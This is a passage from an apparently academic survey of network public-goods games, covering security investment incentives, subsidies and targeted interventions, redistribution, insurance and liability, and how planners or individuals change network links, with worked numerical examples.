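In this model the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the number of defenders and the number of targets each has. Lou and colleagues warn that this is a special case in which several quantities, such as the damage from an attack on a protected target, are exactly zero. In their more general model the price of anarchy stays below a constant, although defenders still over-protect.

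When damage can spread from one target to another, protecting a target makes contagion less likely but also sends the attacker elsewhere. Lou and colleagues computed approximate equilibria for artificial networks and real power grids. When links between targets are weak, dividing control among more defenders leads to more over-investment. When links are strong, dividing control among a moderate number of defenders leads to serious under-investment, but dividing it among very many can come close to the optimum, because the two errors then roughly cancel. Whether more central control would improve security therefore depends on how easily damage spreads.

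### Backups instead of protection

A firm may spend little on security even when it is not free riding. Lelarge extends a result by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb on a single firm minimising its expected costs. If each extra unit of spending reduces the remaining risk by the same proportion as the previous unit, or by a smaller one, the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of its expected loss. For a 10 per cent chance of losing a million dollars, the limit is about 37,000 dollars.

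The firm can also reduce the damage from an infection instead of the risk of one, for example by keeping backups. Economists call this self-insurance. Unlike protection, which benefits the neighbours, backups help only their owner, who can still catch a virus and pass it on.

In a variant of the inoculation game on the star with four leaves, protection still costs 0.3, but people can also pay 0.15 for a backup that cuts the loss from an infection from 1 to 0.1. Even someone who is certain to be infected loses only 0.25 with a backup, less than the cost of protection, so nobody buys protection. In the only equilibrium, all five people have backups and all five are infected. The total loss is 1.25, compared with 1.1 in the better equilibrium without backups and 1.4 in the worse one.

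The best outcome is for the hub to buy protection and the leaves to buy backups, which gives a total loss of 0.98. The hub would have to pay 0.05 more than a backup costs it in equilibrium, and each leaf would gain 0.08. The leaves could compensate the hub, but in this game they have no way to pay it.

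## Payments, taxes and insurance: changing the incentive to invest

A planner, such as a health agency or a city council, cannot choose for people, but it can pay them. If the planner pays person i, for each unit, exactly what a little more of i's investment would be worth to the neighbours, i has a reason to take that value into account. The subsidy is

s_i = δ Σ_j g_ij b_j′

where b_j′ is the value to neighbour j of a little more investment, measured at the profile with the highest welfare.

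On the star with four leaves and logarithmic benefits, welfare is highest when the hub invests 9. At that level, the marginal benefit to each leaf is 0.2 per unit, so the subsidy is 0.8 per unit. The hub then pays only 0.2 per unit and invests until its own marginal benefit falls to 0.2, which happens at 9. The subsidy also removes the equilibrium in which the leaves invest. If they invested 1 each, the hub would add 5, and the leaves would then stop investing.

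To set this subsidy, the planner must know who benefits from whose investment and how much they would value a little more of it at the optimum, which nobody has yet observed. The value of extra investment at current levels is a poor guide. In the equilibrium where the hub invests 1, a little more investment is worth 1 per unit to each leaf. If the planner paid the hub the sum of these values, 4 per unit, it would be profitable for the hub to invest without limit.

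The star is an easy case because everyone has the same benefit function and only the hub should invest. At the optimum, the last unit's total value to the five people equals its cost. The hub gets a fifth of that value, so the subsidy must cover the other four fifths of the cost, whatever the benefit function is. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, derive the same rate, 1 − 1/N of the cost, for a security game in which one of N users should do all the investing. When benefits differ, the number of people alone does not determine the rate.

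Too large a subsidy reduces welfare more than too small a one here. With a subsidy of 0.7, the hub invests 5.7 and welfare is 13.30, not far below the maximum of 14.03. With a subsidy of 0.9, it invests 19 and welfare falls to 10.96. Subsidizing everyone at the same rate is riskier still. If all five people receive 0.8 per unit, each wants a total of 9 invested between themselves and their neighbours. In one equilibrium every leaf invests 9, and welfare is −10.4, compared with 4.76 in the worse equilibrium without any subsidy.

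*Dynamic interventions with limited knowledge in network games* (2022) proposes protocols for planners who know less than this, though it leaves general payoff functions to later work.

### Where to aim a limited budget

Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2020), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, ask how a planner should spend a fixed budget. They give person i the payoff

U_i = β_i x_i − x_i²/2 + κ Σ_j g_ij x_i x_j + P_i

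Here β_i is i's incentive to invest regardless of what others do. The interaction κ is negative for substitutes and positive for complements. P_i collects any effects of other people's choices on i's payoff that do not alter i's own choice. The best reply is

x_i = β_i + κ Σ_j g_ij x_j

The planner moves first and changes the incentives from their present values β̂_i to new values β_i, subject to

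Σ_i (β_i − β̂_i)² ≤ C

where C is the budget. People then play the equilibrium of the new game, which is unique if κ is not too large in either direction. Because of the squares, doubling a change quadruples its cost, so it usually pays to spread the money over several people. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2019), in an earlier version of *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, give one reason for such costs. Suppose each node is a whole population whose members choose yes or no and differ in their costs. The cheapest people to persuade are almost indifferent already, and each further person needs a slightly larger payment, so the total rises with the square of the number persuaded. If costs rose only in proportion to the change, the planner would spend everything on one person.

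Changing one person's incentive affects investment throughout the network, which complicates the planner's problem. The planner can simplify it by writing any list of changes in incentives as a sum of eigenvectors of G. If the changes are proportional to one eigenvector, with eigenvalue λ, equilibrium investments change by the same amounts multiplied by 1/(1 − κλ), so the planner can consider each eigenvector separately. In the games that Galeotti and colleagues concentrate on, welfare is proportional to the sum of squared investments, so the multiplier for welfare is 1/(1 − κλ)².

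Take two linked people, Ann and Ben, with κ = −0.4:

| Change in incentives | λ | Investments multiplied by | Squared investments multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: both rise by the same amount | 1 | 1/1.4 = 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Opposite: one rises, the other falls by as much | −1 | 1/0.6 = 1.67 | 2.78 |

If the planner encourages both Ann and Ben to invest, each cuts back in response to the other's increase, so part of the money is wasted. If the planner encourages Ann and discourages Ben, Ben's cut gives Ann more reason to invest, and her increase gives him more reason to cut.

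The same holds on larger networks. When investments are substitutes, the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue has the largest multiplier, and it divides people into two groups with most links running between them. With a large budget, the planner encourages one group and discourages the other. When investments are complements, the eigenvector with the highest eigenvalue matters most, and the planner encourages everyone in proportion to their eigenvector centrality.

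With a small budget, the present incentives also matter, because the planner should change each component in proportion to its present size times its welfare multiplier. Suppose Ann and Ben are rival firms with incentives of 1.2 and 0.8, which is a common part of 1 plus or minus 0.2. Multiplying these components by their welfare multipliers, 0.51 and 2.78, gives 0.51 and 0.56. Ann's incentive should therefore change in proportion to 1.07 and Ben's to −0.05, so nearly all the money goes to Ann, the firm that already invests more.

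The budget a planner needs before it can ignore present incentives depends on the gap between the network's two lowest eigenvalues. Galeotti and colleagues compare two similar-looking networks, one with lowest eigenvalues of −3 and −1.64 and the other with −2.62 and −2.30. At κ = −0.1, the budget that guarantees a nearly optimal result from the lowest eigenvector alone is more than 20 times as large in the second network, because that network has two almost equally good ways to divide people into groups.

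The advice for large budgets can lead to negative investments, because it lowers the incentive to invest for half the people. The model allows this, but people can't take a negative number of vaccines. Galeotti and colleagues note that banning negative investments makes no difference if the budget is small enough.

Raising investment is also not always the aim. In their example of a local public good, residents clear snow from their street, and the city clears some too. Resident i would ideally like an amount τ cleared. The city provides e_i, so the total is

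z_i = e_i + x_i + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j

and the payoff is −(τ − z_i)²/2 − x_i²/2. Residents shovel until their effort equals the remaining shortfall, which makes the equilibrium payoff −x_i². Someone who works hard therefore also has a badly cleared street, and welfare rises when people need to do less themselves. A planner with enough money would have the city clear everything.

The best replies have the earlier form, with β_i = (τ − e_i)/2 and κ = −δ/2, so δ = 0.8 gives the two-person case above. Opposite pushes still have a large effect, but the planner now uses them only to reduce an existing imbalance. Suppose β_i is 1.2 for Ann and 0.8 for Ben because the city clears less snow near Ann's house. If the planner can afford to halve the average β_i, the best plan also removes about 84 per cent of the difference between Ann's and Ben's values.

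Kor, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Distributional Effects of Joint Intervention in Networks*, let the planner divide the budget between changing incentives and changing the strength of links. Arresting gang leaders, for example, may have little lasting effect if the reasons for committing crime remain. Welfare is higher than when the planner can change only incentives. Inequality may rise with a moderate budget, but everyone gets the same payoff if the budget is large enough. The best network is then complete if investments are complements. If they are substitutes, it consists of two groups of equal size, with every possible link between the groups and none within them.

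The result for substitutes does not carry over directly to public goods, because substitutes in this model are rivals whose investments lower each other's returns. Links between the two groups help both sides only because one side's investments have become negative.

### Moving income from one person to another

A planner could instead redistribute income and let people decide what to do with it. For an ordinary public good, this has no effect if it only moves money among people who contribute both before and after. The person who loses a dollar contributes a dollar less, the person who gains it contributes a dollar more, and everyone's private spending stays the same. Peter Warr proved a version of this result in 1983, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian developed it in 1986. If the government taxes contributors to fund the public good, they cut their own contributions by the amount of the tax.

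Allouch found that this neutrality seldom holds when people benefit only from their neighbours' contributions. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo, in their row, have incomes of 10, 12 and 10. A neighbour's unit is worth as much as one's own, and each person wants the public good within reach to equal half the sum of their income and their neighbours' investment. Each then has equal amounts of the public good and private spending, so one number measures how well off they are. The planner now moves 1 from Ben to Ann:

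| | Ann invests | Ben invests | Cleo invests | Total | Public good within reach of Ann, Ben, Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 6, 10, 6 |
| After | 5.25 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 10.5 | 5.75, 10.5, 5.25 |

Total investment rises by 0.5, but the transfer from Ben to Ann makes her worse off and him better off. Ben responds to his lower income by investing less. Cleo loses from Ben's cut but gets nothing from Ann's increase, so she invests more, which lets Ben cut further. He ends up investing 1.5 less, and Ann loses more from this than she gained from the transfer.

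If all three were linked, their investments would change from 2, 4 and 2 to 3, 3 and 2. The total would stay at 8, and everyone would have exactly what they had before.

An extra unit of income for Ben would add nothing to the total in the row, because his neighbours would cut back by as much as he added. An extra unit for Ann would add half a unit. In a 2012 version of the paper, Allouch relates such differences to people's Bonacich centralities and shows that neutrality does not generally hold beyond regular networks, where everyone has the same number of neighbours. In a circle of five people who all follow the rule above and all contribute, a transfer leaves the total unchanged but still affects how much people have within reach. A planner who judged the transfer by total investment would miss its effects on the people it was meant to help.

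### Payments that can stop

The hub's subsidy has to continue, because without it the hub would go back to investing 1. But when a game has several equilibria, a temporary payment may be enough to move people from a bad one to a good one.

Dall'Asta and colleagues illustrate this with the best-shot game on a star. If the leaves are investing, the planner can pay the centre to invest as well. The leaves then stop, one after another. Once all have stopped, the centre has no neighbour who invests, so it keeps investing without payment. A practical example is a firm that wants its employees to share cars so that it needs fewer parking spaces.

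On a star the planner knows whom to pay. On a network the planner cannot see, Dall'Asta and colleagues propose trial and error:

1. Pay a randomly chosen person who is not investing to invest.
2. Let the others adjust. The effects reach people at most two links away.
3. If there are now fewer investors, keep the new equilibrium.
4. If there are m more, keep it with probability t^(−εm), where t is the number of the step, and otherwise reverse the payments.

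The search is certain to end at the cheapest equilibrium if ε is small enough, but ε may have to be very small. One network studied by Dall'Asta and colleagues has 20 people with four neighbours each. It has 128 equilibria: two with four investors, 25 with five, 58 with six, 42 with seven and one with eight. Their guarantee requires ε to be below 1/512. At that value, the planner would still accept an extra investor half the time after about 10¹⁵⁴ steps. A larger ε gives faster results without the guarantee, and Dall'Asta and colleagues call their answer "only theoretical".

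Temporary payments are more promising when investments are complements, because each new investor reduces the payment the next one needs. In the example of eleven firms with linked computers, protection costs 10 but is worth only 7 to a firm if no other firm has it, so the first firm needs a payment of 3. The second then needs about 2.3, the third 1.4 and the fourth 0.4. After that, protection is worth more than it costs to each remaining firm, and the first four also want to keep theirs. Payments of about 7 in total reduce the firms' combined expected loss, including the cost of protection, from 793 to 110. The planner must still prevent firms from holding out for payments they do not need.

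### Making people care more about their neighbours

A planner can also try to change how much people care about one another. Yu, Kempe and Vorobeychik (2021), in *Altruism Design in Networked Public Goods Games*, add a term to the payoff in the yes-or-no game:

U_i = b_i(x_i + n_i) − c_i x_i + Σ_j a_ij b_j(x_j + n_j)

The sum runs over i's neighbours, and a_ij is the weight that i gives to j's benefit. This weight can differ between pairs. For example, parents care more about their children than about strangers. Yu and colleagues chose this approach partly because contacts are hard to change. During a pandemic, for instance, people may ignore a lockdown but still respond to an appeal to protect others.

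A little altruism can raise welfare substantially at first. In the example of five linked people with concave benefits and an investment cost of 2.5, three invest in equilibrium. A fourth investor would gain 2 personally and give the four others 2 each, so that person invests if they put a weight of at least 1/16 on each neighbour's gain. A fifth would gain only 1 and give the others 1 each, so the required weight is 3/8. The fourth investment raises welfare from 52.5 to 60, and the fifth raises it only to 62.5.

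The planner starts with a target profile and a list of possible activities, each with a cost. A general appeal slightly increases the weights between many pairs, a community meeting increases fewer weights by more, and a personal introduction may create one strong tie. The planner wants the cheapest combination that makes the target an equilibrium. This combination must not make people so altruistic that those who should abstain start to invest.

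If the planner can do any amount of each activity, the problem is a linear program because the weights enter everyone's payoff in a simple sum. Computers solve linear programs quickly. If the planner must either do an activity fully or not at all, the problem is NP-complete, even when each activity changes only one weight. It then resembles the knapsack problem, since the planner looks for the cheapest set of activities whose combined effect is large enough. When altruism need not be mutual, Yu and colleagues give a fast method that comes as close as desired to the lowest cost. Mutual friendships are harder to plan because strengthening one changes the choices of two people.

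The calculation assumes that the planner knows how much each activity will change people's concern for one another. Evidence on vaccination and mask-wearing gives little support for this assumption, since appeals to protect loved ones changed people's intentions only slightly. Yu and colleagues also assume that people will follow the planner's suggestion when the target is only one of several equilibria.

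### Why people may stay out of a security scheme

The obvious way to fund a subsidy is to charge those who benefit from the investment. On the star with logarithmic benefits, the hub receives 0.8 for each of its 9 units, or 7.2 in all. If each leaf pays a quarter of this, 1.8, everyone's payoff is 2.81, which is more than either the hub or the leaves get in the equilibrium where only the hub invests.

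But the regulator may not know people's benefits. In their 2013 paper, Naghizadeh and Liu adapt a procedure for finding the right payments. Each user proposes how much everyone should invest, along with a list of prices. The regulator adopts the average of the proposed investments. The price each user pays depends on the price proposals of two other users, so nobody can lower their price by misreporting. Users also face a penalty if their proposed investments differ from those of the next user on the list. In every equilibrium, users invest the optimal amounts, nobody pays a penalty and the taxes add up to zero. Naghizadeh and Liu leave open how users would reach such an equilibrium.

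They call this the Externality mechanism in a later paper and compare it with the Pivotal mechanism, a standard scheme in which each user pays or receives the difference that their participation makes to everyone else. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, prove that no system of taxes can guarantee all of the following in every security game:

- users invest the optimal amounts;
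- everyone prefers taking part to staying out alone;
- the regulator does not lose money.

One counter-example is a star. If one leaf in the logarithmic example stays out, the hub and the other three leaves together do best when the hub invests 7 instead of 9. The leaf that stays out still benefits from all 7 units, so its benefit falls by only 0.45, and it avoids a tax of 1.8. If the hub stays out, it invests 1 and has a payoff of 0.39, so it must receive at least 4.8 to take part.

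| Scheme | Hub receives | Each leaf pays | Regulator's balance | Does everyone want to take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externality mechanism | 7.2 | 1.8 | 0 | No, the leaves do not |
| Cheapest scheme that everyone would join | 4.8 | 0.45 | −3.0 | Yes |
| Pivotal mechanism | 12.9 | 0.21 | −12.0 | Yes |

The scheme fails even though cooperation would raise total welfare by 8.1, far more than the missing 3.0. The regulator cannot collect enough of that gain because each leaf would keep most of its benefit even if it did not pay. If the hub could withhold protection from a leaf that did not pay, that leaf would have to invest 1 itself and its payoff would be only 0.39. Each leaf would then pay up to 4.2 to take part, so the four leaves could compensate the hub.

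In the other counter-example, a system is roughly as secure as its least protected member. In large enough groups, every user would need a payment to join, so nobody would be left to tax.

These examples show that no scheme always works, but one may still work in a particular case. Naghizadeh and Liu studied groups in which each user's risk depends on a weighted sum of everyone's investments. When other people's investments protect a user better than the user's own, a user who leaves the scheme may have to invest heavily while everyone else free rides. Both mechanisms meet all three conditions in those equilibria, but neither does if the user who leaves can free ride instead. The same game can have equilibria of both kinds, so whether a user joins may depend on what they expect the others to do if they leave.

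Both mechanisms fail when a user's own investment protects them better than other people's investment does. They fail by less as users become less dependent on one another, but there is also less to gain from a mechanism then, because users already invest close to the optimal amounts on their own.

A regulator can avoid the problem by making participation compulsory. Naghizadeh and Liu mention that a government could require it of firms that want public contracts, or that suppliers could offer discounts to members. An authority could also order users to invest, but it must be able to monitor them and punish those who do not comply.

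### Insurance and liability

Cyber-insurance, in which a firm pays a premium and the insurer covers its losses from attacks, is one of the most widely studied ways to encourage security, but it can also discourage it. A fully insured firm whose premium does not depend on its protection has no reason to buy any, a problem called moral hazard. Insurance also attracts the firms with the highest risks, which is called adverse selection. Insurers can respond to these problems by inspecting their customers' systems and basing the terms on what they find (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013).

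Even an accurate premium may not reflect the effect on neighbours. Suppose none of the eleven firms has protection. An insurer that covers one firm saves 7 in expected claims if that firm buys protection, so it will offer a discount of at most 7. Protection costs 10, so the firm still declines. But its protection would reduce the expected losses of the other ten firms by 31 in total. An insurer that covered all eleven would save 38 and could pay for the protection itself. If many insurers compete for customers, each considers only the losses of the firms it covers.

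A liability rule makes firms compensate others for the damage their own lack of protection causes. If the other ten firms have protection, one unprotected firm causes them expected losses of 100, ten times what protection would cost it. Liability can in theory give firms the right incentive, but somebody has to establish where an infection came from, which is expensive and difficult, especially if several unprotected firms could have passed it on. The economist Hal Varian has proposed a standard of due care instead, under which a firm pays a penalty after an incident only if it had invested less than a set amount. Investigators then have to check how much the firm invested, but the regulator still has to decide how much is enough, which requires the same knowledge of other people's benefits as setting the right subsidy.

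## Changing who is linked to whom

A planner who cannot pay people may still be able to change who they are linked to. A city can hold meetings where neighbours get to know one another, and a firm can put two teams in the same building. Every link carries benefits, but Bramoullé and Kranton found that welfare can be higher when some links are missing. A new link lets people benefit from more of what others invest, but it also gives them less reason to invest themselves.

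Adding a link can lower welfare in the best equilibrium. Suppose eight people form two separate stars, each with a hub and three leaves, and play the best-shot game with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5. In the best equilibrium, both hubs invest. Everyone gets the benefit for a total cost of 1, so welfare is 7. If the two hubs are then linked, they can no longer both invest in equilibrium, because each would rather rely on the other. When only one hub invests, the other hub's three leaves must invest too, which makes four investors and lowers welfare to 6. In the only other kind of equilibrium, all six leaves invest and welfare is 5.

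The new link has no direct value here, since nobody gains from a second investor. Suppose instead that people choose how much to invest, with δ = 1, a cost of 1 per unit and the logarithmic benefits 2 ln(1 + z). If both hubs went on investing 1 each, the link would raise welfare from 9.09 to 10.71, because each hub would benefit from the other's unit. But one hub stops investing, and welfare in the best equilibrium falls to 8.92.

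Other links can raise welfare. In the best-shot game, two people with no neighbours each have to invest, and their combined welfare is 1. If they become neighbours, only one of them has to invest, and their combined welfare rises to 1.5. The link between the hubs lowers welfare because three leaves relied on the hub that stops investing.

### Choosing links to reach a target

Kempe and colleagues treat changes to the network as a planning problem in the yes-or-no game. The planner starts with an existing network and a price for every possible change: the cost of removing each link that exists and of adding each link that does not. Some changes may be free and others impossible. With a limited budget, the planner looks for a network on which the game has an equilibrium of the desired kind. Kempe and colleagues consider four goals:

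| Goal | Concave, convex or S-shaped benefits | Any benefit function |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone invests | Quick | NP-complete |
| Exactly the people in a chosen group S invest | Quick | NP-complete |
| At least the people in S invest | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| At least r people invest | NP-complete | NP-complete |

When everyone invests, each person's number of investing neighbours equals their degree. To get everyone to invest, the planner therefore needs a network in which every person's degree lies in their investment degree set D_i, the numbers of investing neighbours at which they want to invest.

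Four people are linked in a row, A-B-C-D, and each invests if at least two neighbours do. A and D have only one neighbour each, so all four investing is not an equilibrium. Adding a link between A and D turns the row into a circle. Everyone then has two neighbours, and all four investing becomes an equilibrium.

In the best-shot game, people want to invest only if no neighbour does. For everyone to invest, no one can have a neighbour, so the planner must cut all three links. The number of investors rises from two to four, but because each investment costs 0.5, welfare falls from 3 to 2.

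Under the second goal, the planner can be more selective. In the example of the two joined stars, a planner who wants both hubs and no one else to invest only needs to cut the link between the hubs, which raises welfare from 6 to 7.

### How a matching problem finds the cheapest changes

Kempe and colleagues find the lowest-cost way to get everyone to invest by turning the problem into a search for a lowest-cost perfect matching, which computers can do quickly. A perfect matching pairs every point in a network with exactly one of its neighbours. Each possible pair has a cost, and a method based on Jack Edmonds's work from 1965 finds the perfect matching with the lowest total cost.

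The translation builds on an older one by the mathematician W. T. Tutte, which handles the case where the planner can only remove links and each person needs an exact degree. Suppose A, B and C are all linked to one another. A and B should each end up with one neighbour, and C should keep two. We set up the matching problem as follows:

1. Give each person one ticket for every link they must lose. A and B get one ticket each, and C gets none.
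2. Replace each link with two points, one for each end, and allow these two points to pair with each other.
3. Allow each ticket to pair with any of its owner's link ends.

If the two ends of a link pair with each other, the link stays. If A's ticket pairs with A's end of the link to B, B's end must pair with B's ticket, and the planner removes the link. Pairing A's ticket with A's end of the link to C would leave C's end without a partner, because C has no ticket. The only perfect matching therefore corresponds to cutting the link between A and B. When there are several solutions, we assign half the cost of removing a link to each of its two ticket pairings, so the cheapest matching gives the cheapest set of removals.

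Kempe and colleagues extend this by treating each missing link in the same way, with separate tickets for additions. They also add spare points that can pair with unused tickets, just enough to let a person's degree vary within D_i. This works because concave, convex and S-shaped benefits all make D_i a run of consecutive numbers. If D_i can have gaps of two or more numbers, the problem is NP-complete even when the planner can remove links for free and wants everyone to invest. Such a gap arises, for example, when someone wants to invest if no neighbours or three neighbours invest, but not if one or two do.

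If the goal is for everyone in S to invest and no one else, the planner first deals with the people outside S. If an outsider's number of links to S lies in D_i, the planner adds or removes just enough of those links, whichever is cheaper, to move the number out of D_i. Links between outsiders make no difference. The planner then has to get everyone in S to invest. Only links within S affect this, so the matching method applies again.

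### Why asking for "at least" is harder

A planner who wants at least the people in S to invest, rather than exactly S, must also work out which other people would invest. There may be a huge number of possibilities, so this looser goal isn't necessarily easier to achieve.

Kempe and colleagues prove that this is hard even if everyone has concave benefits and the planner cannot change any links. They start with any network of people with best-shot preferences and add two people, Uma and Vic. Uma is linked to everyone, and Vic only to Uma. Vic also has best-shot preferences, while Uma invests if at most k of her neighbours do. The planner wants Vic to invest.

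Vic invests only if Uma does not, and Uma abstains only if Vic and at least k others invest. As in the game with Tess, this is possible exactly when the original network has an independent set of at least k people. A quick method for solving the planner's problem could therefore also be used to test quickly for large independent sets.

With convex benefits, the problem is hard because links have a cost. If links were free, the planner would add all of them, because an extra link never makes anyone less willing to invest. If they are not free, the planner has to decide whom to recruit. In Kempe and colleagues' proof, every member of S needs k more investing neighbours, and the budget is just large enough to link all of them to the same k outsiders. The outsiders will invest only if they are also all linked to one another. The planner must therefore find k outsiders who are already all linked,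 which is another NP-complete problem.

### An equilibrium that people may not play

Kempe and colleagues' method finds the lowest-cost way to make investment possible in equilibrium. It does not account for whether the investment is worth its cost, as the best-shot row shows. A planner could first choose a target for its welfare and then apply the method, but finding the target with the highest welfare is NP-hard in general.

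People may also play a different equilibrium from the one the planner wants. Suppose the four people have the convex benefits used earlier, in which successive investments add 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each investment costs 2.5. After A and D become neighbours, it is still an equilibrium for nobody to invest, because the first investment would bring the investor a benefit of only 1. If nobody invests at the start, the new link therefore changes nothing.

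Temporary payments could solve this. The planner pays A 1.5 to invest, then B and C 0.5 each. D now has two investing neighbours and invests without payment, and the other three then want to keep investing without further payments. Welfare rises from 0 to 14, at a cost of 2.5 in payments plus the cost of one link. On the original row, the same payments would have no lasting effect. D would never invest, because D's only neighbour is C, and the other three would stop when the payments ended.

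Kempe and colleagues also point out that real planners rarely pay for links one at a time. A community meeting creates many links for a single price, and their method does not allow for this.

### When people choose their own links

A planner's changes may not last if people can make and drop links themselves. In Galeotti and Goyal (2010), in *The law of the few*, people choose both how much to invest and whom to link to. The investment is information, such as comparing the prices of a product. Anyone can open a link to anyone else by paying k, the cost of the time it takes to keep in touch, and both people then benefit from each other's investment:

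U_i = b(x_i + Σ_j g_ij x_j) − c x_i − k × (number of links i pays for)

Everyone has the same benefit function and costs, and the stand-alone amount is again 1. If k is greater than c, a link costs more than investing 1 oneself, so everyone invests 1 and nobody forms links. If k is less than c, people would rather link to someone who invests 1 than invest themselves.

In an earlier version of *The Law of the Few*, Galeotti and Goyal (2008) study strict equilibria, where anyone who changed their choice would be worse off. In these equilibria, a few people, the hubs, make all the investments. The hubs are all linked to one another, and everyone else invests nothing and pays for a link to each hub.

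Total investment is always 1. If one investor strictly gains from linking to another, every other investor would gain too, because the link saves each of them the same amount of their own investment. All investors are therefore linked to each other and have the total investment within reach. Each investor wants exactly 1 within reach, so the total must be 1. This removes much of the uncertainty found on fixed networks, where the total on a star with δ = 1 can be 1 or as large as the number of leaves.

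The number of hubs is limited too. A link to someone who invests x_j saves c x_j, so it is worth forming only if x_j is greater than k/c. Since total investment is 1, there can be at most c/k hubs. If c = 1 and k = 0.3, there can be at most three, however large the group is. The share of people who invest therefore approaches zero as the group grows, which Galeotti and Goyal call the law of the few.

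Hubs emerge even when everyone in the model is identical. If one person can gather information at even a slightly lower cost than the others, that person is the only hub in every strict equilibrium with links, and the others invest almost nothing.

Galeotti and Goyal connect this to surveys of how people get information. In a study of 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about 20 per cent were opinion leaders, and they differed little from the rest in age, income and similar traits. On an internet forum about the programming language Java, about 55 per cent of 13,739 users only asked questions, and 13 per cent only answered them. The shares of opinion leaders and of users who only answered are small but far from zero. They fit the model best if each town or forum consists of many small circles with their own hubs, since the model allows only a fixed number of investors however large the group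 is.

People also pass on what they hear from others. If information travels along any number of links without loss, the best-connected person need not gather any. Galeotti and Goyal call such a person a connector. Suppose one person can gather information most easily and another is the easiest to contact. In the only strict equilibrium, the first person gathers all the information, the second links to the first, and everyone else links to the second.

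### Free choice of links and under-provision

Letting people choose their links does not eliminate under-provision. For example, five people with the logarithmic benefits, a cost of 1 per unit and k = 0.5 form a star in which the hub invests 1. Welfare would be highest if the hub invested 9, as on the fixed star. The hub also has the lowest payoff, 0.39 compared with 0.89 for each leaf. Galeotti and Goyal note that the same choices remain an equilibrium if k is a gift to the person at the other end of the link. The hub would then receive 2 in gifts and do better than the leaves, but it would invest no more, because the gifts do not depend on how much it invests.

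People can also form too few links. At k = 1.2, nobody forms any, and welfare is 1.93. A star whose hub invested 9 would have a welfare of 9.23 after subtracting the cost of its four links. The star gives higher welfare than no links until k reaches about 3.

### Who invests when people differ

*Public Goods in Endogenous Networks* (2017), by Kinateder and Merlino, lets people differ either in what investing costs them or in how much they value the good. On a fixed network, these differences matter only through the amount each person would invest alone. When people choose their links, it also matters whether they differ in cost or in value, because this affects who gains most from a link.

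When costs differ, people with low costs gain least from linking, because the investment a link saves them would have cost them little. In one of Kinateder and Merlino's examples, a link costs 0.33, and investing costs two people about 0.6 per unit and six others about 0.83. The two low-cost people invest about 0.54 each. A link between them would save either one only 0.32, so they do not form it. For someone with a cost of 0.83, the same link saves about 0.44, so all six high-cost people link to both low-cost people and invest about 0.37 each. More generally, the investors form layers, with every possible link between layers and none within them. People with lower costs invest more and belong to smaller layers. Kinateder and Merlino compare this to farming, where inexperienced farmers learn from experienced ones but the most experienced do not learn from one another.

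When valuations differ, the people who value the good most also gain most from links, so they link to one another and form a core. Others link to some or all of the core, and those who value the good least may stay on their own. How much a person invests is then a poor guide to how much they value the good. Here are five of the eight people in another example, in which investment costs 0.3 per unit and a link costs 0.65:

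| Person, by valuation | Amount wanted when alone | Links to core members | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in the core) | 9.50 | 2 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 7.35 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 5.21 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 3.25 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

Person 8 wants the least but invests twice as much as person 4, because for someone who wants so little, even a link to the largest investor would not be worth its price.

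In large groups, most people receive no links. Kinateder and Merlino find that links reduce inequality between these people if they differ in costs, because those who would do worst alone gain most from free riding. If they differ in valuations, links increase inequality, because those who would do best alone gain most.

The efficient network is a star whether people differ in their costs or in how much they value the good. If costs differ, the star may exclude the people with the lowest costs after the hub, because they can easily provide for themselves, whereas if valuations differ, it may exclude those who value the good least.

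### Links of adjustable strength

Some of these patterns arise only because a link must exist at full strength or not at all. In *Local Public Goods with Weighted Link Formation*, Kinateder and Merlino (2022) let people who differ in valuation buy links of any strength from 0 to 1, at a price proportional to the strength. In this model, person 7 in the table can invest 0.95 at a cost of 0.285, or get the same amount for 0.27 through a link to person 2 at 42 per cent of full strength. Person 7 therefore stops investing, and the arrangement in the table is no longer stable.

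Kinateder and Merlino prove that people now invest only after linking at full strength to everyone in the core. Only people with the highest valuation can be in the core, those with higher valuations never invest less than others, and nobody is isolated if there are any links. Total investment equals what the person with the highest valuation would invest alone. Kinateder and Merlino assume that people who are indifferent about strengthening a link do so. In the example, person 1 either invests the whole 9.5, or invests 7.2 while the next four people add 2.3 between them. An observer could infer much about people's valuations from their investments and links, which was impossible with all-or-nothing links.

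When a link needs the agreement of both people, a network is pairwise stable if nobody wants to drop a link and no two people both want to add one between them. If links are all-or-nothing, there may be no such network, and people may keep adding and dropping links in a cycle. Philippe Bich and Julien Fixary, among others, have studied links that vary in strength, for which pairwise stable networks exist under broad conditions.

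*Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games* (Fixary, Castera and Laraki, 2026) extends the existence result to people with limited time and to links that join whole groups. Anyone can weaken a link they belong to, but it can be strengthened only if every member gains and has time to spare. A stable network exists if payoffs change continuously and no member's payoff falls and then rises again as any one link grows stronger. The applications include Bramoullé and Kranton's public goods model.

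The theorem does not guarantee a unique outcome. In one of Fixary and colleagues' examples, a researcher with one unit of time belongs to all three possible projects and values them equally. Every way of dividing that time among the projects is stable. Without the time limit, the only stable network is the one in which all three projects run at full strength.

### Would a planner's links last?

The link between A and D, which turned the row of four into a circle, is likely to survive if people invest. With the convex benefits, A and D each get 3.5 when all four people invest. If A dropped the link, A would do best to stop investing and would get only 1, from B's investment, so A would give up as much as 2.5 to keep it. But if nobody invests, the link brings no benefit, and people will drop it if it takes any effort to maintain. The planner therefore has to get investment started before the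 link disappears.

The cuts in the best-shot game are less likely to last. After the planner separates the two stars, both hubs invest and each gets a payoff of 0.5. If a link costs 0.1, either hub can raise its payoff to 0.9 by restoring the link and no longer investing.

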